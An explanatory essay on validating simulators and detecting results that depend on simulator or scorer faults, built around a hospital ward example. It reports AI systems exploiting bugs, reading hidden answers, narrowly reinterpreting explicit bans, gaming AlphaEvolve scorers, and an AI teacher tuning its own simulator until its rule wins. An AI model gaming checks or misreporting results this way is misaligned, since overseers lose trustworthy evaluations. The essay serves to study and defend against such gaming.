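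All of these comparisons are more convincing if the hospital keeps the data from the AI beforehand. For example, it could withhold next winter's records, write down the program's predictions and the pass mark, and then check the predictions against the records once. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, describe how a weaker version of this goes wrong. Hydrologists would tune a model to one part of their data and test it on the other. The model typically did badly on the second part, so they tuned it again, which made the test part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". If the AI revises its program after seeing the withheld records, the hospital needs to test the new version on records from another winter.

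### Can anyone validate a model?

Oreskes and colleagues go further and argue that validating a model of a natural system is impossible, if validation means establishing that the model represents reality accurately. They give three main reasons:

- Natural systems are open. A model of groundwater needs to know how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, and people can measure this in only a few places.
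- Different models can produce the same output. Two errors may also cancel out, so that a faulty model looks correct.
- Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is a logical fallacy. Someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may also stay at home in sunshine.

They accept that successful predictions make a model more probable, especially if the predictions are numerous and varied. But they also cite a review of five studies that checked hydrological models against later events, and none of the models had predicted those events accurately. Such models typically fail because their basic picture of the system was wrong or because conditions changed unexpectedly.

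The usual reply is that a model is validated for a stated use. Oliver and colleagues point out that Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but engineers rely on it every day because its errors are too small to affect their predictions. They conclude that people can judge the validity of a prediction but not of a model in general. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2024) lists fitness for purpose as one of several ways to understand a model's quality, and notes that the choice among them affects what an evaluator has to examine. If the standard is fitness for purpose, the hospital's model of its wards can be false in some respects as long as it predicts well enough whether holding patients will help.

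Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply and object that somebody has to decide which purpose counts and how much error is acceptable. A model of a nuclear waste site could be "adequate" for showing compliance with regulations that are themselves inadequate. They also report a hydrologist's suggestion that people may have to choose a more achievable standard when no model can meet the original one.

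The reply seems right about what the hospital needs, and much of the remaining dispute is about what "validation" means. But the objection matters more when an AI helped choose the purpose. The ward AI's outcome measure ignores waits in the emergency department, so a simulator could predict readmissions perfectly and still be unfit for deciding whether to fill beds with people who could go home. Oreskes and colleagues also advise scientists to be suspicious when asked to use a model to validate a predetermined result, which is close to what the managers were doing when they ran version 6.

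### Simulated people who sound right

Validation is hardest when language models play the people in a simulation, because their behaviour can be convincing without being accurate. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that used such simulations in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and 22 used such checks as their main method. Some studies used a language model to judge whether language models' output was realistic, which Larooij and Törnberg call obviously circular. Most studies ran the simulation only once, although the same model can behave differently each time.

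About half of the studies did compare their results with something objective, but the comparison often didn't fit the research question. For example, researchers who want to know how a social media algorithm affects what people share learn little from checking that the simulated posts read like human ones. Larooij and Törnberg want the comparison to match the model's purpose, use data from real people, and hold up over several runs.

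Comparing simulated users with real people can reveal differences that a casual reader would miss. One study in the review reproduced the "herd effect" on Reddit, where early likes and dislikes influence later ones, but the effect was stronger among the simulated users than among people. This difference matters because a policy decision usually depends on the size of the effect.

Even a good match may be misleading, because the language model's training data probably included the earlier research that described the pattern. In one simulated epidemic, the agents stayed at home and quarantined much as people did during COVID-19. A model trained on accounts of the pandemic might reproduce this behaviour but still be bad at predicting what people would do under a new policy. This is another reason to seal data, preferably data produced after the model was trained.

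*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) uses "Fluency Fallacy" to mean people's failure to notice an agent's invalid decision when it comes with a fluent explanation. The paper cites an experiment in which judges mistook the language model GPT-4.5 for the human participant 73% of the time. If a model can pass for a person that often, asking experts whether a simulated nurse seems realistic is a weak test.

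Pattern-oriented modelling, a method from older simulation research, is a partial remedy. It requires a model to reproduce several patterns at once, at different levels. A simulated ward might have to match the length of individual stays, the daily rise and fall in occupancy and the yearly number of readmissions. A wrong model is less likely to match all three than to match only one. But Taillandier and colleagues warn that the method works less well for language models, because nobody can inspect their decision rules.

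They also propose testing whether the simulated conversations matter by replacing the language models with simple agents that never interact but make each choice as often as the models did. If the overall result stays the same, the conversations did not contribute to it. In the ward, if the simulated nurses hold 70% of eligible patients, the test could replace them with random draws that give each eligible patient a 70% chance of being held. If the saving did not change, it came from the 70% rate alone, and the managers could then ask whether real nurses would hold that many.

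Taillandier and colleagues consider language-model agents valuable in training games and, under some conditions, for exploring ideas. They consider precise forecasts of a policy's effects methodologically unsupported if the agents run without an explicit simulation framework. That is a sensible default, but a simulator that repeatedly predicted the results of real interventions in advance would deserve more trust, whatever produced its agents' behaviour.

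### Holding a few patients

The ward program's fixed formulas are easier to inspect than a language model, but only a trial or a natural experiment can test the AI's advice.

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to the patients' health keeps them in hospital. Suppose patient-transport drivers at a neighbouring hospital went on strike for three days last winter, so patients who needed transport had to stay, however well they were. The analyst could compare their readmissions with those of similar patients who left full wards by transport in the weeks before the strike. The comparison is imperfect because the AI's rule is to wait until occupancy falls, and the wards may still have been full when the strike ended.

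A trial gives the hospital more control. When a patient is ready to leave a ward that is more than 90% full, a coin toss decides whether the patient goes home or waits, and doctors can overrule it for safety. By the earlier calculation, the hospital needs about 62 patients in each group. Holding ten patients a week for an average of one day would take up one or two beds at a time, and enrollment would take a little over six weeks.

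Before the trial, the hospital writes down how many of the 62 held patients it expects to come back. It predicts about 6 if rushed discharge is real, and about 19, the same as in the other group, if full wards simply have sicker patients.

The result could also fall in between. If 12 held patients came back, the best guess would be that holding removes about half of the extra risk. Holds would then have to average less than half a day to free more bed-days than they use. But 62 patients per group are too few to reliably distinguish a 20% readmission rate from a 30% one, which would take nearly 300 per group.

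Even if the first trial clearly succeeded, part of the advice would remain untested, because a few holds a week can't show what happens when the whole ward follows the rule. The hospital could next assign whole weeks at random to the holding rule or to current practice, then count readmissions among all patients and the hours people wait in the emergency department.

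## Looking for results that depend on simulator faults

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. It often trains in a simulator because practice there is quick and harmless, but it can then learn to rely on the simulator's faults as well as its accurate parts.

Any search for a high-scoring plan carries the same risk. The hospital's trial takes several weeks to test one rule on real patients, while the AI can try thousands of rules in the ward program overnight and report the one that scores highest. The program may be badly wrong about that rule even if it is roughly right about most of the others, because a rule can score highest either by helping patients or because a fault in the program happens to raise its score.

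### Landers, walkers and fireballs

In the late 1990s, the software researcher Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller for the cable system that stops aircraft as they land. Some of the evolved controllers applied forces that would have killed the pilot in a real landing but were too large for the simulator to store. The number overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft and gave these controllers a perfect score.

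In 2020, researchers at DeepMind described a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead locked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) showed that the problem also affects simulators learned from data. They trained a network to predict what happens next in a video game where monsters shoot fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside those predictions. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting, or made fireballs vanish as they began to form. It survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers made the predictions noisier, the trick stopped working reliably, and the agent's survival time fell to 918 steps in the imagined game but rose to 1,092 in the real one.

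### Learned simulators in 2026

Learned simulators have improved much since then, but policies still exploit their faults. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, using a simulator learned from recordings of the real robot. In one early run, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the simulated box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box closer by what the researchers call an "invisible force".

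To improve the simulator, they ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the simulator on the recordings. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. A policy trained in the corrected simulator lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, while one trained in a smaller, less accurate simulator failed all 10.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found a similar fault while planning for a robot arm that moves a cube. When the arm's grasp missed, one of their two learned simulators predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. They point out that improving the planner cannot fix this. So they collected the planner's attempts, retrained the simulator on them and then retrained the planner.

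With one simulator, the planner's "hard" score rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. The tasks were the same as before, not harder ones. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of them, and the hard score measures how much of the remaining 44% the planner gains. The planner's plain success rate rose from 85.3% to 93.3%, which gives the hard score of 84.8% ((93.3 − 56)/44). In the other simulator, where the cube had stuck to the arm, the hard score rose less, from 83.4% to 88.6%. Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. They used a conventional physics simulator as the ground truth, so the result doesn't show how a physical arm would do.

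Both teams could run plans that they expected to fail because a failure, such as a robot hand closing on empty air, would do little harm. A hospital can't find its simulator's faults this way, because putting seven faulty rules into practice could harm patients.

### AlphaEvolve and weak scoring programs

Scoring programs have faults too, even in mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is the program-rewriting system that helped speed up a verifier in the MAX-4-CUT work. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, writes in his post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at exploiting such loopholes, for instance by using degenerate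 solutions or scoring that was too forgiving of approximate answers.

One of the problems, from Paul Erdős, asks whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To show that the answer is no, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The scoring program measured how close to equal the distances were, which made it easy to cheat by placing vertices very close together. If four vertices lie within 0.001 of each other, their distances from a vertex half a unit away differ by at most 0.2%. The polygon then gets a nearly perfect score without helping to answer the question.

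To prevent this, Georgiev and colleagues divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which makes the error a million times larger when that side is 0.001. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex is the same distance from three others, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex is the same distance from four others.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) is closer to the ward case, because language models helped write the simulator. Bérczi studies blow-ups, operations that mathematicians repeat to remove sharp points from a shape. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a value computed from the current shape that keeps falling and can't fall forever. Bérczi simulated a simplified version of the process and used AlphaEvolve to search for such functions.

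In the first few runs, some functions exploited signals that only tracked time, such as the number of new surfaces the blow-ups had created so far. That number grows as the process goes on, so a function can fall steadily just by counting down, whether or not the shape is getting smoother.

Bérczi responded by limiting what the functions could use as input and by adding harder test shapes whenever a function passed too easily. One function passed on all 71 test shapes, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. A later function passed on all 100 shapes in a larger set that included the counterexamples.

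Bérczi also fixed the simulator before each run, so AlphaEvolve could change only the ranking function. The ward AI had no such limit.

### When the simulator prefers the worse plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem in terms of rankings. Let *S*(*π*) be the score of a policy *π* in the simulator, and *W*(*π*) its score in the world. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, *π* and *π′*, such that:

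*S*(*π*) > *S*(*π′*) but *W*(*π*) < *W*(*π′*)

In other words, the simulator ranks two policies one way and the world ranks them the other way.

By this definition, a large error can be harmless. A simulator that doubles the benefit of every rule still ranks the best rule first. A smaller error can do more damage if it changes the ranking. Suppose rule A prevents 10 readmissions a week and rule B prevents 11. A simulator that predicts 10.6 for A and 10.5 for B is within 6% on both, but it ranks A first.

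The paper's main result is that exploitable pairs are almost unavoidable. The result assumes that people can adjust policies by small amounts in any direction, for instance by changing the chance of holding a certain type of patient from 50% to 51%. It also assumes that neither the simulator nor the world gives all policies the same score. Under these conditions, the simulator reverses at least one pair unless it ranks every policy exactly as the world does.

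Any two different rankings must differ somewhere. The theorem also rules out the harmless case, in which the simulator differs from the world only by showing ties where the world has a preference.

The proof compares the small changes that raise each score. Suppose that holding one more patient a week has these effects:

| Patient held | Readmissions prevented in the simulator | Readmissions prevented in the world |
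|---|---|---|
| Surgical | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Medical | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Holding more patients of either type improves both the simulated result and the real one. But if the hospital holds one more surgical patient and one fewer medical patient, the simulated result improves by 0.2 and the real one gets worse by 0.2. Some change will have opposite effects like this wherever the direction of fastest improvement in the simulator differs from the one in the real world. If the two directions match everywhere, the ranking of all policies is the same in both.

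Considering only policies that are close to the best doesn't help, because the theorem applies to them too. A short list of policies may be safer. The managers are comparing just two, the holding rule and current practice, and the theorem doesn't imply that the simulator must reverse that pair. But short lists have no general guarantee either. Earlier work had proved that, for almost any finite set of policies, a faulty reward can differ from the true one without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the same claim about faulty simulators.

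The theorem also gives no information about the size of a reversal. A pair that differs by a thousandth of a readmission would count, even though that difference is too small to matter to any manager.

### How far ahead a faulty simulator can plan

To deal with size, the paper introduces a tolerance, *ε*. A reversal matters only if the simulator prefers one policy by more than *ε* and the world prefers the other by more than *ε*. Let *δ* be the largest difference between the simulator's and the world's probabilities for what happens next, across all situations and actions. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, no reversal that matters can occur as long as the planning horizon is no longer than the "safe horizon":

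*H* = [(1 + *ε*) + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)] / 2

The planning horizon is 1/(1 − *γ*) steps, where *γ* is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. For example, when *γ* = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps.

With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps if *δ* is 0.01 and 101 steps if *δ* is 0.0001. Making the simulator 100 times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about tenfold. Errors build up over a long plan because each wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next.

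The formula gives only a weak guarantee in the ward case. If held patients really have a 30% chance of readmission and the program uses 10%, then *δ* is at least 0.2 and the safe horizon is at most about three steps. Over three steps, a tolerance of 1 is almost a third of the most that any policy could earn. The formula describes the worst case, so the program might do much better. But the hospital can't calculate *δ* without knowing the real readmission rate for held patients.

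### Why the winning score is usually too high

Even a simulator that is right on average will tend to overrate the plan that scores highest in it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this "simulation optimisation bias". They train robot controllers in many versions of a simulator, each with different random settings for properties such as mass and friction. Let *J*(*θ*) be the average score of plan *θ* over all possible versions, and *Ĵ*(*θ*) its average over the few versions sampled.

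1. In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular plan: max *Ĵ* ≥ *Ĵ*(*θ*).
2. Average both sides over all the samples that might have come up. The average of *Ĵ*(*θ*) is *J*(*θ*), so E[max *Ĵ*] ≥ *J*(*θ*).
3. This is true for every plan, including the best one, so E[max *Ĵ*] ≥ max *J*.

The bias is the gap between the two sides of the last line.

For example, suppose two rules each prevent exactly 10 readmissions a week, and the simulator's error is equally likely to add 3 to a rule's score or subtract 3, independently for each rule. There is a three-in-four chance that at least one rule scores 13, and otherwise both score 7. The higher-scoring rule's expected score is 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 7 = 11.5, which is 1.5 too high, even though each rule's score is right on average.

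If the managers average each rule's score over two independent versions of the simulator, the excess falls to about 1.1. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows as the number of versions increases, and they use an estimate of the bias to decide when to stop training. Their controllers then worked on two physical balancing devices without further training.

But averaging can't remove an error that all the versions share. If none of them includes the emergency department, adding more versions won't fix that.

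### Searching over simulators as well as plans

A planner that can't change its simulator can exploit only the faults already in it, but an AI teacher that also writes the simulator can raise the score by changing either the rule it teaches or the simulator's code.

Even choosing among honest attempts can inflate the result a lot. Suppose the AI writes several equally defensible simulators, with independent errors that follow a bell curve, and reports only the one with the best score. In the ward case, suppose also that the holding rule has no effect, and that the simulators' estimates of how many readmissions it prevents each week have a standard deviation of 8.

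| Simulators tried | Expected inflation, in standard deviations | Saving that a useless rule would appear to make |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 20.1 |

With 100 attempts, a useless rule would appear to save about 20 readmissions a week, which is what the ward program shows.

Real versions of a program usually resemble each other, so their errors aren't independent and selecting among them inflates the score less. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large as it would be with independent errors. But the table assumes that the AI writes each version without looking at the earlier scores. An AI that sees why its rule lost can change the line responsible and may need far fewer attempts (the ward AI needed six).

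Trying many versions of the simulator is less of a problem if the choice between them doesn't depend on how the rule scores. If a hospital keeps the version with the most accurate bed counts, there is no particular reason to expect that version to favour the holding rule. But an AI that keeps the version in which the rule wins is selecting for errors in the rule's favour.

### Faults that a bug search can't find

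One response is to have another AI agent search the simulator for bugs. This works if somebody can recognise a fault when they see it. For example, a teleporting box contradicts physics, and a polygon with four vertices bunched together is plainly not a valid answer to Erdős's question.

A simulator's author can write in a false assumption that doesn't contradict anything people know. The ward program's main embedded assumption, a 30% readmission rate, is believable for a hospital, and the code handles it correctly. A bug-finding agent needs a standard to compare the program with, such as a law of physics or a written specification, and nobody has one for rushed discharge.

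Agents that exploit a bug in someone else's simulator also tend to be easier to notice, because they often have to do something strange to trigger it. The aircraft controller, for example, had to apply an absurd force. But a simulator's author can put the fault where sensible plans will trigger it. The holding rule benefits from the 30% line just by keeping patients another night, as the AI advises.

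A bug search is still worth doing. The AI may have left things out without meaning to, and people can often recognise the consequences.

### Five ways to look

The hospital's analyst can look for results that depend on faults in five ways:

1. Vary the parameters. Someone other than the AI should choose a plausible range for each number, and the analyst then compares the rules under many random combinations. If the holding rule wins only when staff can clean a bed in under 20 minutes, the managers should find out how long cleaning really takes.
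2. Shorten the horizon. The analyst starts the simulation from a recorded situation, shortly before the decision that matters, and runs it for a few days instead of a year. This gives errors less time to build up. It works well for bed use but less well for readmissions, which may come weeks later.
3. Inspect the runs that earn the score. The analyst picks simulated patients who came back under current practice but not under the holding rule, and follows them hour by hour. An average can't show that a box teleported or that a cube stuck to an arm it never touched.
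4. Search adversarially. The analyst tells an optimiser to get the best score by any means the program allows, then checks whether the winning plan makes sense.
5. Replay in reality. People carry out the plan and compare the outcome with the prediction. The hospital can do this only with plans that are safe enough to try, such as the small trial.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *WoVR* for shorter runs and for replaying plans. Their learned simulator sometimes showed a robot grasping an object successfully when the real attempt failed. They therefore started some simulated runs close to the critical moment, especially where the current policy had gone wrong. Partway through training, they also ran the improved policy in the actual task environment and retrained the simulator on the results.

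On a standard set of robot tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that also trained inside a learned simulator reached 50.9% with the same amount of data. On the longest tasks, the earlier method did not improve on the starting 13.8%, while Jiang and colleagues reached 35.8%. They also used a better video model, so the shorter runs account for only part of the improvement.

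### Planting faults on purpose

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if people know what it would have caught. They can test this by planting faults in the simulator and seeing who finds or uses them.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted known faults in text games. They gave language models a set of files to explore while playing. In some games, the files included the game's source code, which contained a deliberate bug, and in others they included a hidden copy of the answer. Because the researchers knew where the faults were, ordinary code could detect each exploit without a person or another AI having to judge the model's behaviour.

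Averaged over 12 models, agents exploited the bug in 34.8% of runs and read the hidden answer in 12.7%. Individual models exploited the bug in 8% to 50% of runs, though each had at most a few dozen runs. In another experiment with five models, exploitation generally became more common as the games got harder. If AI teachers behave similarly, they may exploit a simulator's faults most when their concept doesn't work, since that is when it's hardest to win honestly.

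Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, moved the idea to 89 practical computing tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin", with a note saying what the files were for, and recorded every time an agent opened them. They also varied how much they told the agents:

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
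| General warning to avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Explicit ban on reading the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic test, because people can't name a fault they don't know about. It halved the rate for one model and did not lower it for the other. Even the explicit ban could be read narrowly. Another model, GLM-5.2, ran the solution and test scripts and then reasoned that the ban covered only reading them.

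Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because the monitoring detects only the faults they planted. An agent's record with one type of fault may also be a poor guide to how it handles another. Of four models compared on several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 exploited the planted files most often but cheated least on a benchmark with contradictory tests.

The hospital could plant ten faults in a copy of the ward program, such as a bed that becomes free an hour before its patient leaves. If the analyst's search finds only four, a clean result on the original program shouldn't reassure anyone. Finding all ten would make a clean result more convincing, at least for the kinds of faults people think to plant. The hospital could also ask the AI teacher to find the best rule in the faulty copy, and see whether it reports the faults or uses them.

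### Repairing what the attacks find

People can also use attacks to improve a test. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this for the verifiers that grade AI agents' work. They first moved each verifier to a separate workspace that the agent couldn't alter. Then they repeated a loop:

1. A "hacker" agent reads the verifier's code and tries to get full marks without doing the task.
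2. If it succeeds, a "fixer" agent repairs the verifier.
3. The system rejects the repair if it weakens the test, if known honest solutions no longer pass, or if a new agent can't solve the task honestly.
4. The hacker attacks the repaired version.

A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the repairs on 102 computing tasks. The researchers then had stronger models attack the results. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5:

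| What Opus 5 was trying to do | Original verifier | Separate workspace only | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheat after reading the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The loop blocked most attacks by agents that couldn't read the verifier, and it hardly affected honest work. Repeating the search after each repair seems to have helped. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 attacks and made all the repairs at once, with the same protection for honest solutions, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after reading the code.

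The 63.1% figure is the most relevant to an AI teacher that wrote its own simulator, because Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, just as the teacher can read the simulator's. The real risk could be higher, because the teacher also wrote the code it is tested on, while Opus 5 could not change the verifier.

A hospital could use a similar loop on its simulator. One agent would look for rules with impossibly good scores, and another would repair the simulator. After each repair, the simulator would still have to reproduce ordinary weeks from the hospital's records. The loop would also need a way to distinguish exploits from real improvements. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agent had really done the task. Such a judge can detect a missing file or a faked test, but it can't determine from a simulation whether a night's delay would have kept a real patient from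 coming back.

### Holding everyone

In the ward case, the analyst tries an adversarial search. An optimiser searches for the rule with the fewest readmissions, with no limit on how many patients the rule can hold or for how long. The best-scoring rule holds every patient until the simulation ends, so readmissions fall to zero because nobody leaves.

No hospital would do this, so the analyst looks at why the program allows it. When the ward is full, new patients don't enter the simulation until a bed is free. The program has no emergency department for them to wait in and doesn't record the delay. The managers already knew that the AI's outcome measure left out these waits, but now they learn that the program doesn't calculate them at all, so holding a bed carries no penalty in the score.

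The analyst adds a queue for the emergency department and runs the AI's original rule again. If each held bed keeps one person waiting, 100 one-day holds a week cause 2,400 hours of waiting. If the AI is right about rushed discharge, the prevented readmissions eventually free as many bed-days as the holds use. But the holds fall on the ward's fullest days, while the freed beds are spread over later weeks, so some people would still wait longer. If patients from full wards were simply sicker to begin with, the holds would add those 2,400 hours of waiting without preventing readmissions.

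The search does not reveal anything wrong with the 30% readmission rate. When the holding rule prevents a readmission in a run, the patient stays another night, goes home and doesn't come back, as would happen on a real ward if the AI were right.

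## Building a second, independent simulator

The adversarial search did not change the 30% readmission rate, but a second simulator could give the managers reason to doubt it. If other people build one and it predicts that holding patients prevents hardly any readmissions, at least one simulator is wrong, and the managers can look for the reason. If it also predicts that holding patients prevents 20 readmissions, the managers have to ask why the two simulators agree.

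An independent simulator is a second simulator whose errors don't come from the AI teacher's influence or from sources it shares with the first. Few pairs are completely independent in this sense, so it helps to list what they might share:

| What the two share | Error that both would contain | In the ward case |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A bug in a copied component | Both use a routine that frees each bed an hour too early |
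| Specification | A wrong instruction that both programs follow correctly | Both follow a document that sets the rate at 30% |
| Theory | A mistaken idea about what causes what | Two teams write separate specifications, but both have heard the AI's lesson |
| Data | Gaps or chance patterns in the records | Both fit their numbers to records without transfers between wards |
| Training corpus | A misconception common in the text that AI models learn from | Two AI models have read the same articles about crowded hospitals |
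| People | One person's habits or blind spots | The same engineer answers both teams' questions |

The rows near the top are easier to deal with. Any team can write its code from scratch, but even AI models from different companies have probably learned from many of the same web pages.

Two simulators can safely share some assumptions. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, argue that climate models should agree where observations establish how a process works, and need to be independent only where observations leave it uncertain. Likewise, two simulators of a hospital ward can both assume that a bed holds one patient, but they need independent assumptions about how another night in hospital affects a patient who was ready to leave.

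### Same specification, same answer

The easiest way to get a second simulator is to give the AI teacher's specification to another programmer. The new program would contain the same 30% readmission rate, so it should predict the same 20 prevented readmissions a week. A different result would reveal a coding mistake, but a match would show only that both programs follow the specification.

Rewording the document doesn't help much either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) mention an earlier experiment that used three specifications, each in a different specification language. They call the specifications' independence "syntactic only" because one person wrote all three.

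### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Writing separate programs from a shared specification gives less protection than people once hoped, even against coding mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the output that most of them agree on. Two versions can't produce a majority when they disagree, but the disagreement can serve as an alarm. The Airbus A310 had two programs for controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways also used two programs, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

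A second simulator is appealing because two programs with independent failures rarely fail together. If each fails once in a thousand runs, both fail on the same run only once in a million. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent in practice.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for part of an anti-missile system. The program reads radar reflections, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had improved after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more, and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

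Six of the programs never failed, and 23 (including those six) passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some students made the same mathematical mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle they form, which should be 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task required. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Neither distance nor experience prevented shared faults. Each one that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities, and the most experienced real-time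 programmer had several faults in common with other people.

Knight and Leveson warn against generalising from one task. Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that some of these critics misdescribed it. Some evidence also supports the proponents. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) cite a later experiment in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure led to far fewer shared failures.

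### The same task for coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On the million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

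That is a smaller excess than in 1986, but many of the failures were identical. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these, both programs failed exactly the same tests, and in 87 of those 121, the two programs were from different agent systems.

The most common mistake affected two of the 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many agents instead used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle is larger than 90°, but for a flat triangle the circumcircle can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program that uses the circumcircle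 wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions seem hard but not ambiguous, because "fits inside a circle" has only one meaning. Two other conditions were ambiguous about which of two angles to compare with a threshold, and in very close cases the choice changed the answer.

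Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues let all 17,296 possible groups of three vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did little to correct mistakes that the programs shared. At least one group in twenty still failed on 419 tests, because two or more of its programs were wrong on the same test.

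### What to vary

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, looked at which differences between programs make their failures less alike. They used 224 problems from programming contests, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. For each group of programs, they compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have given:

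share of the gain realised = (*V* − *A*) / (*I* − *A*)

Here *A* is the average reliability of the group's members, *V* is the group's reliability when it votes, and *I* is the reliability it would have if failures were independent. For example, if *A* is 0.88, *V* is 0.91 and *I* is 0.95, voting has achieved 3/7 (0.43) of the possible gain.

| Programs in the group | Share realised by three programs | Share realised by five |
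|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

So the best first step in getting a second opinion on a piece of code is to change the model. Changing the language helps a little, and rewording the prompt hardly helps. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

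Programs can also fail in different ways for the same reason. One problem was to work out how values on a grid were connected. Thirty-four faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most of them relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. Two ward simulators could likewise give different numbers because of the same wrong idea, so disagreement doesn't prove that they are independent.

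Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models. Today's best models would make fewer mistakes on contest problems, but the study can't show how often they would make the same ones.

Pairing a person with a model may work better than pairing two models. Almeida and colleagues compared thousands of AI-written programs with thousands that people had submitted to a programming website before language models were common. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same test. For one task, among programs that failed on average once in 10,000 tests, pairing two human programs reduced failures by a factor of 168, two AI programs by 3,345, and one of each by 6,342. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 10,000.

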